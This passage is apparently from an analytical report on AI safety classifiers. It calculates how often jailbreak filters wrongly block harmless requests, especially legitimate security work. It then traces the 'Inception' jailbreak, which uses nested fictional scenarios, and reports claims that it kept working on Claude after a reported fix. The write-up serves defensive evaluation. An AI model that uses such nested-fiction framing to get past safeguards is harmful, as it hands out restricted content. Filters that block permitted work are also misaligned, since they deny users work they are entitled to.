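The table applies this formula to four rates from the systems described above. The number of harmful requests and the share blocked are invented.

| False-positive rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Setting used to compare Conf-Guard with other classifiers | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | Earlier Constitutional Classifiers, as given by UNU | 3,800 | 2.4% |
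| 0.1% | Setting used to compare Anthropic's probes | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | Anthropic's 2026 system on production traffic | 500 | 16.0% |

Even at the lowest rate, about five in six blocks are mistakes. That may be acceptable if the 95 harmful requests are very dangerous and a blocked programmer loses only a minute. But a provider shouldn't treat a block as proof of bad intent, for example by closing the user's account automatically.

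The same arithmetic shows why two stages help. A probe that escalates 5.5% of exchanges would send 55,000 of the million requests to the second stage. Blocking all of them would be intolerable, but if the system blocks about 600, the second stage clears nearly 99% of what it receives, and most users never notice the check.

False alarms also add up for heavy users. A programmer whose agent makes 200 requests a day, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm, has this chance of at least one:

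1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Legitimate security work is more likely than other requests to trigger a false alarm, because it resembles the requests that the filter is supposed to block. Suppose that 20,000 of the million requests are legitimate security work, and that the filter wrongly blocks 5% of them but only 0.05% of the other requests. It would block 1,000 security requests and about 490 others. The overall rate would be only about 0.15%, but two-thirds of the false alarms would come from security work, which makes up 2% of the requests. A provider should therefore report a separate rate for coding, and preferably another for security work.

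Anthropic gave the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 a wider safety margin than in any earlier launch, accepting more false alarms as a result. The company argues that the extra blocking let it offer the model's other abilities to the public.

### Keeping a fix in place

People keep finding new jailbreaks, and companies keep replacing the models that their filters protect, so a fix can stop working. This may have happened with a jailbreak called Inception.

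*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a security team at Carnegie Mellon University. David Kuzsmar reported one of the two jailbreaks, Inception, which uses nested fictional scenarios. Almost the same wording worked on all eight services the advisory lists as affected, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The advisory rates the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warns that a motivated attacker could use them to get harmful content on many subjects.

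According to the advisory, various affected companies had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. However, its company-by-company record includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in its architecture. The record lists the status of six other companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as unknown, with no statement received. It also marks DeepSeek as unaffected by Inception, although the main text lists it as affected. The advisory therefore doesn't show which services had a working fix.

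In December 2026, a security researcher claimed that Inception still worked on Claude. The claim appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a news item on a Greek technology site that links to IEEE Spectrum for the claim and doesn't name the researcher. It reports that the researcher and colleagues at CERT described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude, and that Anthropic marked the reports as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market listing, the researcher retried the same Inception prompts and found Claude vulnerable. The researcher also says Anthropic doesn't answer emails about such problems.

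This is a second-hand account of one person's test. Its importance depends on how harmful the answers were and which Claude model the researcher used, since Anthropic's models have different safeguards. But if the same prompts worked after Anthropic marked them as resolved, the fix either never covered that model or stopped working later.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced plans for a team to monitor important channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. A general jailbreak such as Inception might not qualify for that programme if it was reported for another Claude model or a subject other than cybersecurity.

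Developers can guard against this kind of lapse by keeping every reported jailbreak as a permanent test and running it on each new model and filter before release. They should include reworded versions, because a filter can learn to block only the original prompt. For simulated sessions, the tests should also include harmless notebooks in the same layout, so that a filter that blocks every notebook fails.
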